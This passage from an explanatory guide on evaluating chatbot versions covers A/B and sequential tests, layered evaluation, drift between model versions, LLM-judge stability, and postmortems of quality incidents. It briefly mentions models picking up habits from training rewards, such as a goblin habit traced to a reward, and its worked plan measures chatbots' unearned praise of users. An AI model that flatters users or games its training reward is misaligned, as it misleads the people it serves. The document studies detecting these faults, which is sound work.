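The sequential probability ratio test goes further and allows a check after every observation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses it to calculate how much text it takes to tell which of two models predicts words better. For user votes, suppose the developer wants to know whether the new version wins 55% or 45% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. After each decisive vote, it calculates how many times more probable the results are under the first rate than under the second:

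ratio = (0.55/0.45)^(wins − losses)

The test stops when the likelihood ratio exceeds 19 (95/5) or falls below 1/19, which happens as soon as either version is 15 votes ahead. If the true win rate is 55%, this takes 136 votes on average, compared with 268 for a fixed sample with the same error rates.

If the versions are equally popular, the test still declares a winner, essentially at random, after an average of 225 votes. A contest that ends early also exaggerates the lead. For example, a result of 30 to 15 gives an apparent win rate of 67%. The first votes come mostly from the heaviest users, so a company should run an A/B test for at least a full week even if the votes reach the boundary sooner. An obvious danger to users is a reason to stop immediately, regardless of the statistics.

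### The layers in Anthropic's guide

Different methods also suit different moments in a product's life. Anthropic's guide recommends six:

| Method | When to use it | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic evaluations | On every change, before launch | Repeatable, and exposes no users | False confidence if items don't resemble real use |
| Production monitoring | After launch | Shows how people really use the system | Problems reach users first |
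| A/B tests | For significant changes, with enough users | Measures outcomes such as task completion | Slow, and reveals little about causes |
| User feedback | Continuously | Brings unexpected problems, with examples | Sparse and self-selected |
| Reading transcripts | Every week | Catches subtle faults | Slow, with uneven coverage |
| Structured human studies | To calibrate LLM judges or settle subjective questions | Careful ratings by several people | Expensive |

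Anthropic compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If three layers each miss 30% of faults independently, only 2.7% get past all three. Layers that share a weakness offer much less protection. For the GPT-4o update, for example, thumbs-up clicks were both a training reward and part of the A/B test.

The guide also distinguishes two kinds of automatic test. Capability tests contain tasks that the system often fails, leaving room to improve. Regression tests contain tasks that it should nearly always pass, so a falling score suggests that something has broken. Tasks move from the first group to the second as the system masters them. But a single failure in a regression test is weak evidence that an update broke something. If a system passes each of 200 tasks 99% of the time, 87% of runs will contain at least one failure. A developer should therefore repeat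 a failed task several times before blaming the update.

Reading transcripts also exposes faults in the tests. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. After the team fixed these problems and gave the model less restrictive software to work with, the model scored 95%.

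### Measuring change between versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early attempt to track a commercial model, shows how much the result depends on the test items. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. A gap of 95 points on 500 items is too large to be due to chance.

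All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could tell primes from composites. They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of lost capability.

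Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This seems to contradict the critics, since a model that always guesses "prime" would score 50%. The choice of composites probably explains the conflict. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about two thirds of such numbers are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors so that a model couldn't answer from the last digit.

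Much of the decline came from a change in how GPT-4 followed instructions. The prompt asked it to reason step by step, but its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When Chen and colleagues didn't ask for reasoning, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. The critics are right that this isn't proof of lost ability, but a product that relied on the old prompt had still become worse.

To measure change fairly, a developer has to keep everything else fixed, starting with the test items. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports that an application's success rate fell significantly over 38 runs, and attributes this to the test growing from 59 scenarios to 133 harder ones. Reporting the original 59 separately would have shown whether the application had declined. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set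 of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change.

Scores also depend on the settings used to run the model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the same unmodified model scored up to about 3 points differently on different servers, so a developer should rerun the old version alongside the new one instead of relying on last year's score. The reasoning setting had a far larger effect. Training on data that was 75% harmful lowered one model's score by about 1 point when it reasoned before answering, which was within the noise, but by 30 points with reasoning switched off.

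The LLM judge has to stay the same as well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of models used to score essays. All five changed how severely the judge scored, and four clearly changed its agreement with human raters. Agreement rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell by roughly 0.1 on a weighted kappa with version 4.6. A developer who updated the judge and the chatbot together couldn't tell which had caused a change in the scores.

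Commercial judges don't stay available forever. During that study, the provider restricted access to Sonnet 4, which the researchers noticed within hours because they kept sending the judge the same check prompts. A developer can prepare by storing anchor answers, which are old replies with human ratings, and having both judges score them before the switch. With 200 anchors, if the two judges disagree on 8% of them, the estimated shift between them has a standard error of about 2 points. That is too imprecise to track small changes, so the new judge should re-score all the stored replies from the old version, which costs very little. The human ratings on the anchors then show whether the new judge is more accurate or just stricter.

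Each new version of a language model still needs some human labels, even if the judge is unchanged. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* correctly argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after an update, but an update that makes replies longer can change those biases.

Fixed items eventually become contaminated, meaning that they or close copies of them enter a model's training data. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is ChatGPT is getting worse over time?* (2023) lists contamination among three hard problems in evaluation. A practical defence is to write fresh items for each release by the same procedure and run both the old and new versions of the model on them. Suppose the new version leads by 6 points on 1,000 old items but by 1 point on 1,000 fresh ones. If the versions differ on 20% of items, the 5-point discrepancy is about 2.5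 standard errors, which is good reason to suspect contamination and to trust the result on the fresh items.

### When users noticed first

A model can also get worse without a new version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September. One sent some requests to servers configured for very long inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in software that translates code for Google's chips, sometimes made the model drop the most probable next word.

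Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from normal variation. Its benchmarks didn't show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

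An average would miss this because the routing bug initially affected only 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. Even if every affected answer had failed, the average would have dropped by 0.8 points, and detecting that drop in a paired test with 20% disagreement takes about 24,500 items. But if a fault leaves an unmistakable trace in 0.8% of answers, checking about 370 answers gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters and decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

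The harm was also uneven, which the average didn't show. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. In the worst hour, 16% of requests were affected. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message.

Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new instruction that limited the length of its messages. At first, neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the problems users reported. The length limit had passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude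 Code's standing instructions, and wants more of its staff to use the same build as the public.

The lower reasoning default was a different kind of error. Anthropic's tests had correctly shown that it made answers slightly worse and waits much shorter, but users valued that trade-off differently.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. No evaluation had flagged the habit. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for a count, and OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. Later, OpenAI broke the mentions down by setting and found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate elsewhere. OpenAI used this breakdown to trace the habit to a training reward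 that favoured such words.

User reports can also be misleading. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation of complaints about OpenAI's coding agent. The team found several small faults but no single large one. One was a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found that users' setups had become more complex. To distinguish such changes from a decline in the model, a company can keep a small random group of users on the old version for a few weeks after a release and compare complaint rates. This comparison wouldn't reveal a server fault that affects both groups, so live monitoring is still necessary.

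### One complete plan

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot that should be more helpful without flattering people more. Before collecting any data, it sets a margin of 3 points for the overall share of good replies and 2 points for unearned praise. It then gathers four kinds of evidence:

1. Both versions answer 2,000 prompts, some old and some fresh, and an unchanged LLM judge marks every reply.
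2. People rate both replies to 150 randomly chosen prompts from that set, without knowing which version wrote them.
3. Experts read 100 random conversations that volunteers have had with the new version.
4. If nothing alarming appears, a two-week A/B test follows. The judge marks one random reply from each of 10,000 users per version for unearned praise, and people check a sample of its marks. Another 1,200 users each choose between answers from both versions, which is enough to detect a 55% win rate if about a third of the votes are ties.

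If the squared correlation (ρ²) between the judge's score differences and the human ones is 0.5, the 150 labelled pairs combined with the judge's scores are as informative as about 279 labelled pairs alone. A ρ² of 0.5 is optimistic for paired comparisons. With a correlation of 0.25 (ρ² ≈ 0.06), the top of the range in the translation data described earlier, the equivalent would be only 159 pairs. Even with the equivalent of 279 pairs, the standard error of the gap between the two versions is 2.7 points if people's verdicts on them differ for 20% of prompts.

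| Evidence | What a good result could justify | What it could not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks on 2,000 prompts | The judge scores the new version higher | People would agree |
| 150 labelled pairs, combined with the judge's marks | If the scores are equal, any decline is probably under 4.4 points | The decline is within the 3-point margin |
| 100 conversations with no fault | Faults that readers would notice affect at most about 3% of such conversations | Flattery hasn't risen from 1% to 2% |
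| 1,200 votes | Users prefer the new version's answers when they see them | The answers are better for them |
| Marked replies from the A/B test | Unearned praise is not noticeably more common in ordinary use, if the human checks support the judge | Other faults haven't become more common |

The weakest part of this plan is the number of human labels. If the versions are equally good, the labelled pairs have only about a 30% chance of showing that the new one is within the 3-point margin. Raising this to 80% takes about 1,050 pairs. At $0.083 a rating, these cost about $174, so a developer using crowdworkers should buy them. With oncologists at $83 a rating, they would cost about $174,000, and improving the judge or accepting a wider margin would be more sensible.

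Now suppose the results conflict. The judge puts the new version 3 points ahead, but the corrected estimate is +1 point, with a 90% interval from −3.4 to +5.4. In an early trial of the vote, users prefer the new version in 56% of decisive comparisons, but the experts report that it praised weak plans in 4 of the 100 conversations. The developer stops and investigates, because the corrected score hasn't met the margin and the experts have identified a specific fault that users might enjoy. If the developer had combined the results into an index, this version would probably have been approved.

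The developer writes 400 new prompts that resemble ordinary requests for feedback and has blinded raters check both versions' replies. The raters find unearned praise in 28 replies from the new version and 8 from the old, including 4 prompts where both versions gave it. The increase is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 7.5. The whole interval is above the 2-point margin, so the developer should not release the new version, regardless of the votes.

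If the two versions had been at fault equally often and had differed on 5% of the prompts, the upper end of the 90% interval would have been 1.8 points. That would have been low enough to reject the experts' specific criticism of the new version, but the developer would still have needed more human labels to show that overall quality had stayed within its margin.
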